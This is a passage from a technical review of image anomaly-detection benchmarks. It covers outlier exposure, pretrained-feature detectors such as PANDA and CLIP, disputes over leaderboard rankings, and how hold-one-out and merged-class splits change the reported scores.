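The combination did better than either part on all ten classes. Outlier exposure helped most with airplanes, the hardest class for the self-supervised detector.

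On the 30 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure alone seemed to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues took the outlier images from ImageNet-22K, the full version of ImageNet, excluding the thousand categories in the standard version. The resulting detector averaged 56.1%, barely better than guessing, while self-supervision reached 85.7%. They concluded that self-supervised detectors could surpass fully supervised ones by a wide margin.

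### The 56.1% result overturned

Ruff and colleagues later contradicted that conclusion in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, where they repeated the experiment with the same normal images and source of outliers. An ordinary classifier with the loss above averaged 97.7% on the ImageNet classes, and their own version of the focal loss averaged 97.5%.

| Detector | Outside images | CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes |
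|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| CSI | No | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Focal loss, 2019 | Yes | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Focal loss, repeated | Yes | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |

Nobody has established what went wrong in 2019. The original code for the experiment is not public, and Ruff and colleagues found that the exponent in the focal loss made little difference. They suggest that the training batches may have contained unequal numbers of normal images and outliers. This is plausible, since each ImageNet class has only 1,300 training images and the pool of outliers is very large. If nearly every image in a batch is an outlier, a network can reach a low loss by classifying every image as an outlier.

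The hypersphere classifier in the last row is a relative of Deep SVDD. It sets the probability that an image is normal to $e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$, so that only images mapped close to the origin count as normal. Its loss is $\|\phi(x)\|^2$ for a normal image and $-\log(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2})$ for an outlier. Without outliers, this is Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin. With them, the network can no longer collapse, because mapping every image to the origin makes the loss on outliers infinite. (In practice, Ruff and colleagues replaced the squared distance with a measure less sensitive to extreme values.)

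On photographs, the sphere had no advantage over an ordinary classifier when there were plenty of training outliers. One would expect it to have one, because it encloses the normal data from all directions, while an ordinary classifier separates its features with a flat boundary and an outlier unlike any in training could easily land on the normal side. Ruff and colleagues took the result as evidence against the common assumption that anomaly detection on images needs specialised methods.

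### How few outlier images are enough

The classifier also needed surprisingly few outliers. With 64 random images, Ruff and colleagues' classifier already beat the earlier 85.7% on the ImageNet classes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments after CSI had raised the best result to 91.6%, and the classifier needed about 256 images to beat that. The hypersphere classifier did better only with fewer than 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 or about 32 on ImageNet.

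Using more varied outlier images helped, but less than one might expect. In one test, Liznerski and colleagues drew all the training outliers from a single CIFAR-100 class. A network trained to separate cars from beavers detected images of things other than cars well, even though the test set contained no beavers.

The next experiment used only a single outlier image. For each normal class, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the image that gave the highest AUROC on the test set. With these images, the hypersphere classifier averaged 79.3% AUROC on ten of the ImageNet classes, and the ordinary classifier averaged 75.5%. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 77.7% and 69.9%, respectively.

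Choosing the image that gave 79.3% required the test outliers, so no one could expect that score in practice. A bad choice of image is risky, since a search for the worst one brought the ordinary classifier down to 26.3% on the ImageNet classes, far below chance. The best single image helped about as much as 32 random ones. For ships, the best images for the hypersphere classifier were brownish outdoor scenes. Images with colours like those of the normal class were often among the worst.

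Ruff and colleagues propose that so few images are enough because a photograph contains information at many scales, from its overall layout to its finest texture, so each one provides many examples of how an image can differ from the normal class. To test this, they blurred the 64 outlier images used in training. Even slight blurring substantially lowered the score on the ImageNet classes. The result fits their hypothesis, but it has another possible explanation. If all the training outliers are blurred and all the normal images are sharp, a network can separate them by sharpness alone, which does not help it detect the sharp outliers in the test set.

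### Bias from training outliers

The same kind of shortcut can appear without any deliberate blurring. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, added tiny web images to a detector built on pretrained features. The detector's score rose from 96.2% to 98.9% on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 95.6% to 91.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 97.3% to 94.5% on photographs of cats and dogs. They explain the drop on Fashion-MNIST by the fact that the web images are in colour while both the normal clothes and the outliers are grey, so the network can learn to detect only colour.

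A detector can also become biased towards outliers like those in its training data. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of outliers. For each class of outlier, it measured recall, the share of outliers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, tops were the normal class and shirts were the training outliers. Recall rose for shirts and for similar clothes such as pullovers. For dissimilar items such as boots, it stayed the same or fell significantly. When sneakers were the training outliers instead, recall rose to at least 80% for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little for the rest. Recall therefore fell most when the training outliers resembled the normal class. Using shirts and sneakers together improved detection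 of most classes but still made trousers harder to detect.

The effect was larger in data on misuse of the radio spectrum. Training on one type of narrowband signal raised recall for that type and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but lowered recall for two wideband types by more than 50%. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in all four detectors they trained with outliers.

The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ helps to explain this. A classifier trained to separate shirts from tops approximates this ratio with shirts as the outliers. For a boot, both densities are close to zero, so training does not determine its score. A detector trained only on tops would at least have detected that a boot is far from any top.

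*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias with colour. The normal data were red digits of any kind and the digit 1 in any colour. A classifier trained against letters in various colours scored 98%. One trained only against blue digits scored 75%, even though blue digits, unlike letters, were genuine anomalies. To show what the classifier had learned, the researchers trained a generator to alter each anomaly until the classifier classified it as normal. For the classifier trained on blue outliers, the generator produced sensible normal digits only from blue anomalies.

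Random photographs probably avoid the worst of this on CIFAR-10 because they differ from any one class in so many ways. The choice of collection does not seem to matter much either. The publishers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive content, and the 2024 experiments used CIFAR-100 instead, reaching 96.0% compared with 96.1% in the earlier work. But random photographs are less useful when the outliers are subtle. When the normal classes were textures such as "braided" or "cracked", Liznerski and colleagues' best detector trained from scratch with outlier images reached only 73.3%.

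### Nearest neighbours in pretrained features

Pretrained features require no guess about outliers during training. The simplest detector of this kind, DN2, involves no training on the benchmark at all. It passes each normal image through a large network already trained to classify ImageNet, and stores the list of numbers φ(x) that the network computes just before its final classification layer. For a new image, the anomaly score is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the stored images:

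$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|.$$

Reiss and colleagues report 92.5% on CIFAR-10 for this method, above the 90.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues achieved by training a network for each class. Kernel density estimation on pixels is about as simple but scored far lower, so the improvement comes almost entirely from the features.

Pretrained features are particularly useful when normal images are scarce. On a set of 200 bird species with about 30 training images each, DN2 scored 95.3% and the self-supervised detector 64.4%. Reiss and colleagues also tested images unlike those in ImageNet. On aerial photographs, DN2 scored 93.0% and the self-supervised detector 73.3%. On microscope images of white blood cells, the two scored 87.4% and 57.7%. Reiss and colleagues found no dataset on which pretrained features were worse. Researchers also widely use such features to find industrial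 defects.

Rotation prediction, however, gets worse when it starts from a pretrained network. The score of Hendrycks and colleagues' detector fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. Pretraining raised the network's accuracy at predicting the rotations of outliers from 51.6% to 61.3%, while its accuracy on normal images fell slightly. A network is worse at detecting outliers when it can orient them by common cues, such as the sky.

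### Why long fine-tuning destroys useful features

PANDA, the main method of Reiss and colleagues, adapts the pretrained network to the normal class using the same loss as Deep SVDD, the average of $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$, where c is the average feature vector of the normal images before adaptation. This is meant to draw the features of normal images closer together so that outliers stand out. It works at first because the features of normal images move towards c faster than those of outliers, which leaves the outliers relatively farther away.

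If training continues, the outliers also move close to c. As with Deep SVDD, the loss is lowest when every image maps to c. Features that distinguish trucks from horses don't help lower the loss on horses, so training can erase them. This collapse does more damage to a pretrained network, because its features were good before fine-tuning. A researcher can't tell from normal images when to stop, because the loss keeps falling while detection gets worse.

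Reiss and colleagues tried three remedies. One is to stop after a fixed number of training steps. Another is to save the network at several points during training, divide an image's distance from c by the average distance of the training images at each point, and use the largest ratio as the score. The third, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining:

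$$\sum_{x}\|\phi(x)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{0}$ is the pretrained value of weight i, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. A large $F_i$ means that even a small change to the weight would damage ImageNet classification.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Fixed stopping point | Best saved network per image | Elastic penalty |
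|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Aerial photographs | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Adaptation raised the CIFAR-10 score to 96.2%. On cats and dogs, using a fixed stopping point made results worse, which shows the risk of choosing a stopping point without outliers to check it against.

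### Contrast around the mean

Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that fine-tuning with a contrastive loss ruined pretrained features even faster, although contrastive learning had done better than Deep SVDD's loss when training from scratch. Pretrained features of a single class all point in roughly the same direction from the origin, and this compactness makes outliers easy to detect. Training mostly undoes it because the contrastive loss tends to spread the features over the whole sphere, the problem that Sohn and colleagues had described.

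Their solution is to measure angles from the centre of the normal data instead of from the origin. They scale each feature vector to length 1, subtract the average c of the scaled vectors, and apply the usual contrastive loss to the result:

$$\psi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}-c,\qquad
-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\psi(x),\psi(x^+))/\tau}}{\sum_{x'\neq x}e^{\mathrm{sim}(\psi(x),\psi(x'))/\tau}}.$$

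As before, $x^+$ is another altered copy of the same image, and x′ runs over all the other copies in the batch. For example, two normal images with the features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only about 11 degrees apart when measured from the origin, and the ordinary loss would push them away from each other. After the features are scaled and their average is subtracted, they point in opposite directions. This is as far apart as two directions can be, so training mainly has to bring copies of the same image together.

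The frequently cited score of 98.6% combines this loss with a particular network, a vision transformer (ViT). The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method:

| Pretrained network | No fine-tuning | PANDA | Mean-shifted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 85.6% | 82.4% | 95.7% |
| EfficientNet | 89.3% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| ResNet152 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| ViT | 95.7% | 95.8% | 98.6% |

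Another of Reiss and Hoshen's results suggests a smaller benefit from fine-tuning. With ResNet152 and no fine-tuning, comparing only the directions of the feature vectors, not their lengths, raised the score from 92.5% to 95.8%, close to the 96.2% that PANDA reached with fine-tuning. Training with the mean-shifted loss also collapses eventually, though more slowly than with PANDA, so it too needs a stopping point.

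### Detection from a class name

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes it possible to detect outliers without any training images from the benchmark. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Training makes the feature vector of an image more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts in the batch.

Liznerski and colleagues turned CLIP into a detector with two captions. For horses, they are "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of something". If a is the image's cosine similarity to the first caption and b its similarity to the second, the anomaly score is

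$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{100(a-b)}}.$$

If a photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.26 and 0.22, its score is about 0.02. A photograph of a truck with similarities of 0.18 and 0.21 scores about 0.95. The vaguer caption plays much the same role as μ, since it describes images in general and the normal class is compared against it.

Without fine-tuning, this CLIP detector averaged 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning CLIP with normal images and outlier exposure raised the CIFAR-10 score to 99.6%. But on MNIST, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 59.0%, while a kernel density estimate on pixels scored 86.9%. Handwritten digits are easy for a method that compares pixels, but CLIP apparently learned little about them from captioned web images.

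CLIP uses no training images from the benchmark, but it uses the name of the normal class. When that class is "horse", other one-class detectors are given 5,000 horse images without the name and must extract what the images have in common. The word "horse" may be more informative than those images for a model trained on captions.

### Do these detectors belong on the benchmark?

Hayashi and colleagues examined the one-class CIFAR-10 leaderboard on Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, as of 19 April 2024. The top nine entries, with scores from 96.2% to 99.6%, all used pretrained models, and two also used outside outliers. CSI, in tenth place, was the highest entry that used neither. Only ten of the 24 entries they list met their definition of learning from one class. One of the others appeared, from the description in its paper, to have trained on labelled anomalies.

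The other entries break the paper's rule against using real data from other classes. The paper argues that a model pretrained on ImageNet is a multi-class classifier and that outlier exposure is two-class classification, so new one-class methods should not have to beat either. It would accept pretraining only on wholly artificial images, such as patterns generated from formulas. It again grants that these distinctions don't matter to someone who only wants to catch anomalies.

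Reiss and colleagues take that practical view, arguing that pretrained features are available at virtually no cost and that how well a detector could do without any outside data is mostly of academic interest. Liznerski and colleagues question whether experiments with pretrained models are sound. They also note that some users cannot adopt such a model, for example because it is too large for their hardware or raises security concerns.

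The two sides are largely answering different questions, so separate rankings would be more useful to both. A single ranking is misleading because the scores of pretrained detectors depend so little on the normal training images. When these are cut to 200 per class on CIFAR-10, CSI's score drops from 94.3% to 81.3%, while that of Reiss and Hoshen's detector, which uses a ResNet152, drops only from 97.2% to 96.5%. CLIP reaches 98.5% without any normal training images. Such results are weak evidence about how well a method learns from one class, though they are good evidence about the pretrained features.

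Pretraining does not guarantee a high ranking either. Two of the pretrained entries on the 2024 leaderboard scored only 86.5% and 83.7%. Hayashi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one class erased what those networks had learned about other classes.

### Overlap between pretraining and test classes

A more specific objection is that pretraining already covers many of the classes used as test outliers. ImageNet's thousand categories include airliners, several kinds of truck and over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on them has learned from labels to distinguish many of the classes treated as unknown in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. For this reason, Liznerski and colleagues left the detectors pretrained on ImageNet out of their comparison on the 30 ImageNet classes.

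For CLIP, they cite its developers' finding that removing data that overlapped with the test sets made little difference on average. This is only partly reassuring, because the developers looked for copies of the same images, and CLIP's training data would still have included many other captioned photographs of trucks and frogs.

Pretrained features also help on aerial photographs and blood cells, which are far from ImageNet, so overlap with ImageNet's classes cannot be the whole explanation. But these results don't measure how much of the CIFAR-10 score depends on familiar classes. Measuring that would require pretraining a network on data with everything resembling the test outliers removed. Outlier exposure comes closer to this standard, because researchers exclude the benchmark's own classes from the outside images. Even so, training on outside images of cars and beavers may prepare a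 detector for test images of cars and frogs better than a real user could count on.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The highest score on the CIFAR-10 split still appears to be the 99.6% that Liznerski and colleagues reported in 2022. It ranks first on HyperAI's undated leaderboard, *Anomaly Detection On One Class Cifar 10*, which also includes GeneralAD (99.3%) and BLISS (99.1%), both missing from Hayashi and colleagues' list. Both rely on pretrained models, and their inclusion moves CSI down to twelfth place.

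The split no longer usefully separates detectors that use outside data. The top four entries on HyperAI's list differ by half a percentage point, whereas changing the pretrained network moved DN2's score by ten points. Some researchers have therefore made the task harder. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) treats GeneralAD as the best method for a single normal class and compares its own method with it on CIFAR-10 with several normal classes at once.

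Detectors that learn from the normal class alone have room to improve on CSI's 94.3%. Yamaç and colleagues were still using the split in September 2026 to compare reconstruction-based detectors.

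## Experiments that change which classes count as normal

A researcher with a labelled dataset can treat more than one class as normal. In a ten-class dataset, for example, nine classes can be normal and the tenth can supply the outliers, or several classes can be merged into one normal group. The same detector can score very differently on these versions. Researchers disagree about which version is closest to real use, and about whether the detector should be given the class labels of the normal images.

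### Ahmed and Courville's objections

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that researchers were building OOD benchmarks without considering what a detector is for. In use, a model should tolerate a different camera or stronger image compression and flag an image only when the content changes. What counts as content depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. Cross-dataset benchmarks don't separate changes in content from changes in style, because two datasets usually differ in both.

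To show how little a detector needs on such benchmarks, Ahmed and Courville built a very crude one that fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel and ignores shapes. They measured average precision, for which the chance level is the share of outliers in the test set. With all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the detector scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five common cross-dataset tests. It scored only 58.1% on the fifth, which consists of small crops from photographs of scenes, but measuring how many edges an image has gave about 87.5% there. On hold-one-out splits of CIFAR-10, the detector averaged 11.2%, where guessing gives 10%. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, since cross-dataset tests usually have about as many outliers as normal images and chance is then near 50%, but the detector still did much better relative to chance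 on four of those tests than on the hold-one-out splits.

One-class splits also stay within a single dataset, so this criticism does not apply to them. Ahmed and Courville discourage them because CIFAR-10 was designed for telling many kinds of objects apart, and training a detector on only one kind has nothing to do with that purpose. They add that people who have a single normal class usually want to find subtle variations of the same object. A bottle factory, for example, needs to find cracked bottles, and testing a detector on frogs and trucks does little to show whether it can find them.

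The recommended default is the hold-one-out split, repeated with each class as the outlier. Repetition matters because classes differ in incidental ways. Ringneck snakes are small, so people tend to photograph them in their hands, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could score well on these classes by flagging hands or tarmac. Averaging over many divisions into normal and outlier classes reduces the effect of such incidental differences, which could decide the whole result if the experiment used only one division.

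Some applications, such as noticing an undiscovered species or an unfamiliar disease, need finer distinctions. For these, Ahmed and Courville made five ImageNet subsets of closely related classes and again held out one class at a time. Their basic detector used the maximum softmax probability of a classifier trained on the remaining classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance level | Average precision | Classification accuracy |
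|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 96.0% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 88.2% |

Scores for the spiders were barely above chance. Even on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was 96% accurate, held-out automobiles scored only 14.1%, presumably because the classifier confidently labelled many of them as trucks.

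Training the classifier to also predict how an image had been rotated raised average precision on CIFAR-10 to 40.2% and accuracy to 96.8%. The gains on the ImageNet subsets were small. Higher accuracy did not always bring better detection. When Ahmed and Courville blanked out a random square near the centre of the training images, accuracy rose slightly, to 96.3%, but average precision fell to 34.4%.

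All of these detectors had class labels for the normal data. Moving from a one-class split to the benchmark as Ahmed and Courville ran it therefore changes both the number of normal classes and the information the detector receives about them.

### The same detectors on different splits

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, which introduced DN2, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) replied that both settings occur in practice. Ahmed and Courville partly concede this, since their complaint about real single-class problems concerns the choice of outliers. Monitoring a machine whose readings so far all come from normal operation is one such problem.

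Bergman and colleagues also ran two detectors on both splits of CIFAR-10, without class labels in either case:

| Detector | One-class split | Hold-one-out split |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric transformations | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| DN2 | 92.5% | 71.7% |

Both detectors lose more than 20 points of AUROC. A probable reason is that an outlier now needs to resemble only one of nine normal classes to be mistaken for normal. A held-out cat, for example, looks much like a dog, and dogs are normal. When dogs are the only normal class, cats are one of nine kinds of outlier, and most of the others are easy to detect.

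Cohen and Avidan (2021), in *Transformaly*, adopted the hold-one-out split as a complement to the one-class split. They also criticized the one-class split because outliers far outnumber normal images in its test set, although real anomalies are rare. This imbalance makes the test unlike real use, but it doesn't inflate the AUROC.

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) tested a split in between, with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer as normal and the other five classes as outliers. *PANDA*'s detector, which averages 96.2% on the one-class split, scored 66.6% on this one. Two other detectors, US and FCDD, scored 51.3% and 55.0%, and adding 10,000 outside images from CIFAR-100 raised FCDD to 71.8%. The paper's own detector, UniAD, scored 84.4%. PANDA pulls all normal features towards one centre, which seems poorly suited to data that include both airplanes and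 cats. But the split also separates similar classes, such as automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, so the variety of the normal data may not be the only cause of PANDA's drop.

*Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) applied the hold-one-out idea to whole scenes, using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. An image counts as an outlier if it contains a chosen object, such as a microwave, and the normal images come from the same broad category but lack that object. The outliers are therefore much closer to the normal data than a frog is to a truck, but the definition of an anomaly is rather arbitrary, since a set of kitchen photographs gives no reason to look for microwaves in particular.

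### Loose and tight boundaries

In *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2021) merged classes to simulate normal data that contain several unlabelled kinds of object. They split CIFAR-10 into "things" (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks) and "living" (the six animals), and divided the MNIST digits by shape into curly, straight and mixed. A detector trains on one group without class labels, and the outliers come from the other groups.

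They criticise one-class detectors for drawing one loose boundary around all the normal data. Suppose the normal data form two round clusters in the plane, each with a radius of 1, centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). The smallest circle around both has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 6. Its area is 18 times that of the two clusters together, and nearly all of it is empty. An outlier at (0, 0) is far from every normal example, yet a detector that scores by distance from the centre rates it as the most normal point. A tight boundary around each cluster would exclude it.

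Some one-class detectors avoid this limitation. A support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel can enclose the clusters separately, and nearest-neighbour methods do so automatically. Deep SVDD is more prone to it because its training pulls all the normal data towards a single point. To bring birds and horses together, the network must rely on features they share, which ships may also have.

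Park and colleagues' own detector, CLAD, makes up the missing labels:

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal images and keep its codes.
2. Group the codes into ten clusters, adjusting the encoder at the same time so that the clusters become more distinct.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict each image's cluster.
4. Flag test images for which the classifier has low confidence, after two standard refinements that widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

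The softmax no longer fails, because the classifier has ten classes to distinguish, even though nobody labelled them.

| Normal group | One-class support vector machine | Deep SVDD | CLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly digits (0, 3, 8) | 69.9% | 81.7% | 94.0% |
| Straight digits (1, 4, 7) | 87.4% | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| Mixed digits (2, 5, 6, 9) | 54.8% | 69.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 things | 51.9% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
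| CIFAR-10 living | 67.7% | 52.7% | 72.8% |

In ordinary one-class splits, where each class is normal by itself, Deep SVDD averages 69.2% over the four vehicle classes and 61.9% over the six animals. Merging the classes lowered its scores to 65.0% and 52.7%, although it should have made the task easier in one respect, since trucks no longer count as outliers among automobiles. Merging helped CLAD, whose clusters have more to pick up when the normal data is more varied. Its score rose from 69.5% to 74.9% for vehicles and from 65.3% to 72.8% for animals.

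CLAD did worse than Deep SVDD in some experiments. On single MNIST digits, CLAD averaged 91.0% and Deep SVDD 94.8%, perhaps because splitting one digit into ten clusters creates boundaries where there should be none. On German traffic signs, Deep SVDD scored higher on three of the six groups, including warning signs (73.4% against 64.9%). Park and colleagues also chose ten clusters by comparing detection scores for different numbers of clusters on the digit groups, so CLAD benefited from information about the outliers. The benefit was probably small, because CLAD beat Deep SVDD on those groups with any number of clusters above four.

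Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) used the same method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*. They clustered the unlabelled images and then treated the clusters as classes for a standard supervised detector.

### When class labels help

Clusters are a substitute for labels. To study how much real labels help, Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared detectors trained on the same images with and without labels.

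The theory describes the normal data as a graph. Each point is a copy of a normal image that has been altered, for example by cropping or blurring. The link between two copies is stronger the more likely they are to come from the same original. Labels add a link between copies of any two images from the same class, so each class becomes a dense group. Each point gets k features from the k strongest patterns of connection in the graph. A network trained with a suitable contrastive loss learns the same features, so the theory applies to networks that researchers can train. An outlier gets its features from its links to the normal points.

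Du and colleagues measure how well a linear classifier can separate normal points from outliers in these features. In simplified notation, their bound on the improvement from labels is

$$\text{gain}\ \ge\ \frac{C\varphi}{N+M}\,\big[1+a^2\,(2N^2-b^2)\big]\,q^2.$$

N is the number of normal points, M is the number of outliers, φ is the weight given to labels, and C is a positive constant. Links between outliers and normal points have strength a, and links among normal points have strength b before labels are added. The last factor, q, measures how strongly normal points are connected to the labelled classes, including classes other than their own.

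Since b² is always less than 2N², the guaranteed gain grows with a, which means labels help most when the outliers are close to the normal data. In Du and colleagues' example, a network trained without labels on two breeds of cat may mix in a third breed, and labels help separate it. A dog is easy to separate with or without labels. The gain is also larger when b is small, because labels then add connections that the images alone did not provide.

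Besides some technical assumptions, the bound requires the k-th pattern in the graph to be more than k times as strong as the next one. This condition is easy to meet, since Du and colleagues found gaps of several thousand on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where k is at most 512. A more serious limitation is that the "gain" is the difference between two upper limits on the error. Reducing an upper limit does not guarantee a lower error, though they report that the limit and the error behave similarly.

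The paper tested the theory with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. In the main experiment, the linear classifier was trained on three quarters of the outliers and tested on the rest. The last two columns of the table come from a separate evaluation that used no outliers for training and scored each image by its distance to normal neighbours.

| Outliers | Trained on outliers, no labels | Trained on outliers, labels | Neighbours, no labels | Neighbours, labels |
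|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 85.93% | 89.01% | 58.57% | 74.31% |
| House numbers | 99.96% | 99.97% | 93.85% | 86.31% |
| Textures | 99.80% | 99.86% | 61.68% | 81.11% |
| Places | 99.98% | 99.99% | 70.68% | 85.28% |
| Scenes, resized | 99.95% | 99.91% | 57.91% | 85.89% |
| Scenes, cropped | 99.20% | 99.35% | 75.50% | 83.23% |

These results are good evidence that labels usually help, but much weaker evidence that they help mainly with near outliers. In the first two columns, labels add about three points for near outliers and almost nothing for far ones, as the theory predicts. But the far outliers left no room for improvement, because a classifier that has already seen thousands of house numbers separates them almost perfectly with or without labels. When the outliers are removed from training, labels add 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and an average of 12.4 on the far sets, so the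 contrast between near and far mostly disappears. Results on the far sets range from a gain of 28 points on resized scenes to a loss of 7.5 on house numbers.

In a one-class split, no detector can learn from labels that distinguish one normal class from another. This is a fair test when the application also has only one class, but when a user has a labelled dataset with many classes, a one-class score probably understates how well a detector could perform.

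### Defining semantic shift by what the labels distinguish

Labels also determine which changes a classifier can notice at all. Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, used this to give "semantic shift" a formal definition. In the simplest version, each of k classes is a round cloud of points with centre $\mu_i$, and the semantic difference space is

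$$S=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\},$$

which contains every direction that can be built from the differences between class centres. All directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained to convergence ignores the covariate space completely.

For example, if two classes have their centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), S is the horizontal direction. Outliers centred at (0, 10) are far from both classes, but they differ from the first class only vertically, so the classifier cannot distinguish them from that class. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with one class it has none and the classifier cannot detect any shift. This is a geometric version of the softmax's failure when K = 1.

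Long and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of dogs. One classifier learned 100 breeds as separate classes, and another learned them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Both were then used to recognise images of 26 new breeds as outliers among the familiar ones. The first classifier reached 74.0% and the second 51.4% with the maximum softmax probability as the score. The other 14 detection methods also stayed close to chance with the second classifier.

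The relevant difference can also be style. Another experiment used pictures in several styles, such as photographs and paintings, and trained networks to recognise either the object or the style. The object-trained network detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1%, and the style-trained network with 51.4%. For quick line drawings, a style missing from the training data, the object-trained network scored 80.4% and the style-trained network 94.8%. Ahmed and Courville had argued that what counts as content depends on the task, and here it depended on the training labels. The separation was incomplete, because the object-trained network still detected the drawings fairly well, but its AUROC fell to 53.0% when clip art was the new style.

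The proofs concern classifiers, so they do not rule out detection on one-class splits by other means. The version for nonlinear networks also needs strong assumptions, such as independent inputs. The proofs also suggest what artificial labels contribute. A network trained to predict which of four rotations was applied to images of cars has four classes, so its semantic difference space consists of whatever distinguishes an upright car from one on its side. Eyeglasses fall outside that space, which fits with rotation confidence failing in Sohn and colleagues' eyeglasses test.

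Long and colleagues also use the idea to assess benchmarks. They freeze a trained classifier, fit a linear probe that separates normal images from half of the outliers, and measure its AUROC on images from both groups. The result estimates how much information about the outliers the network's features contain, which they then compare with what real detectors achieve. With ImageNet as the normal data:

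| Outliers | Probe trained on outliers | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of ImageNet's own classes) | 66.5% | 58.9% |

Detectors have little room to improve on iNaturalist. SSB-Hard is more useful because the features contain information that no detector yet uses. ImageNet-V2 images belong to the normal classes, so a low score there is not a failure. These results depend on the network as well as the dataset, and a detector that has no labelled outliers may be unable to match a probe trained on them.

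### Neighbourhood leakage and inverted rankings

*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, June 2026) showed that on hold-one-out splits, simple detectors without labels often rank the held-out class as more normal than the normal data, and that this depends on which class is held out.

They relate this to how much the classes overlap, which they measure by neighbourhood class leakage. For each image i in a labelled set, find its k nearest neighbours $\mathcal N_k(i)$ and compute the share that belong to another class:

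$$\ell_k(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_k(i)}\mathbb 1[y_j\ne y_i].$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. A cat image whose five nearest neighbours are two cats, two dogs and a frog has a leakage of 0.6. The leakage of the dataset is the average over all its images. This value depends on the image representation, because neighbours in pixel space need not be neighbours in a network's feature space. If neighbours were random, a dataset with ten classes of equal size would have a leakage of about 0.9.

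Overlap between classes can reverse the ranking. Suppose each image is described by a single number, with four cars at −7, −2, 2 and 8 and three deer at −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5. Using one neighbour per image, the cars at −2 and 2 have a deer as their nearest neighbour, and the deer at −1.2 and 1.5 have a car. Four of the seven images leak, so the leakage is about 0.57. Suppose the anomaly score is the distance from 0. If the deer are normal and the cars are outliers, every car scores higher than every deer, and the AUROC is 100%. If the cars are normal and the deer are outliers, the same score gives 0%, and negating it would only swap the two results.

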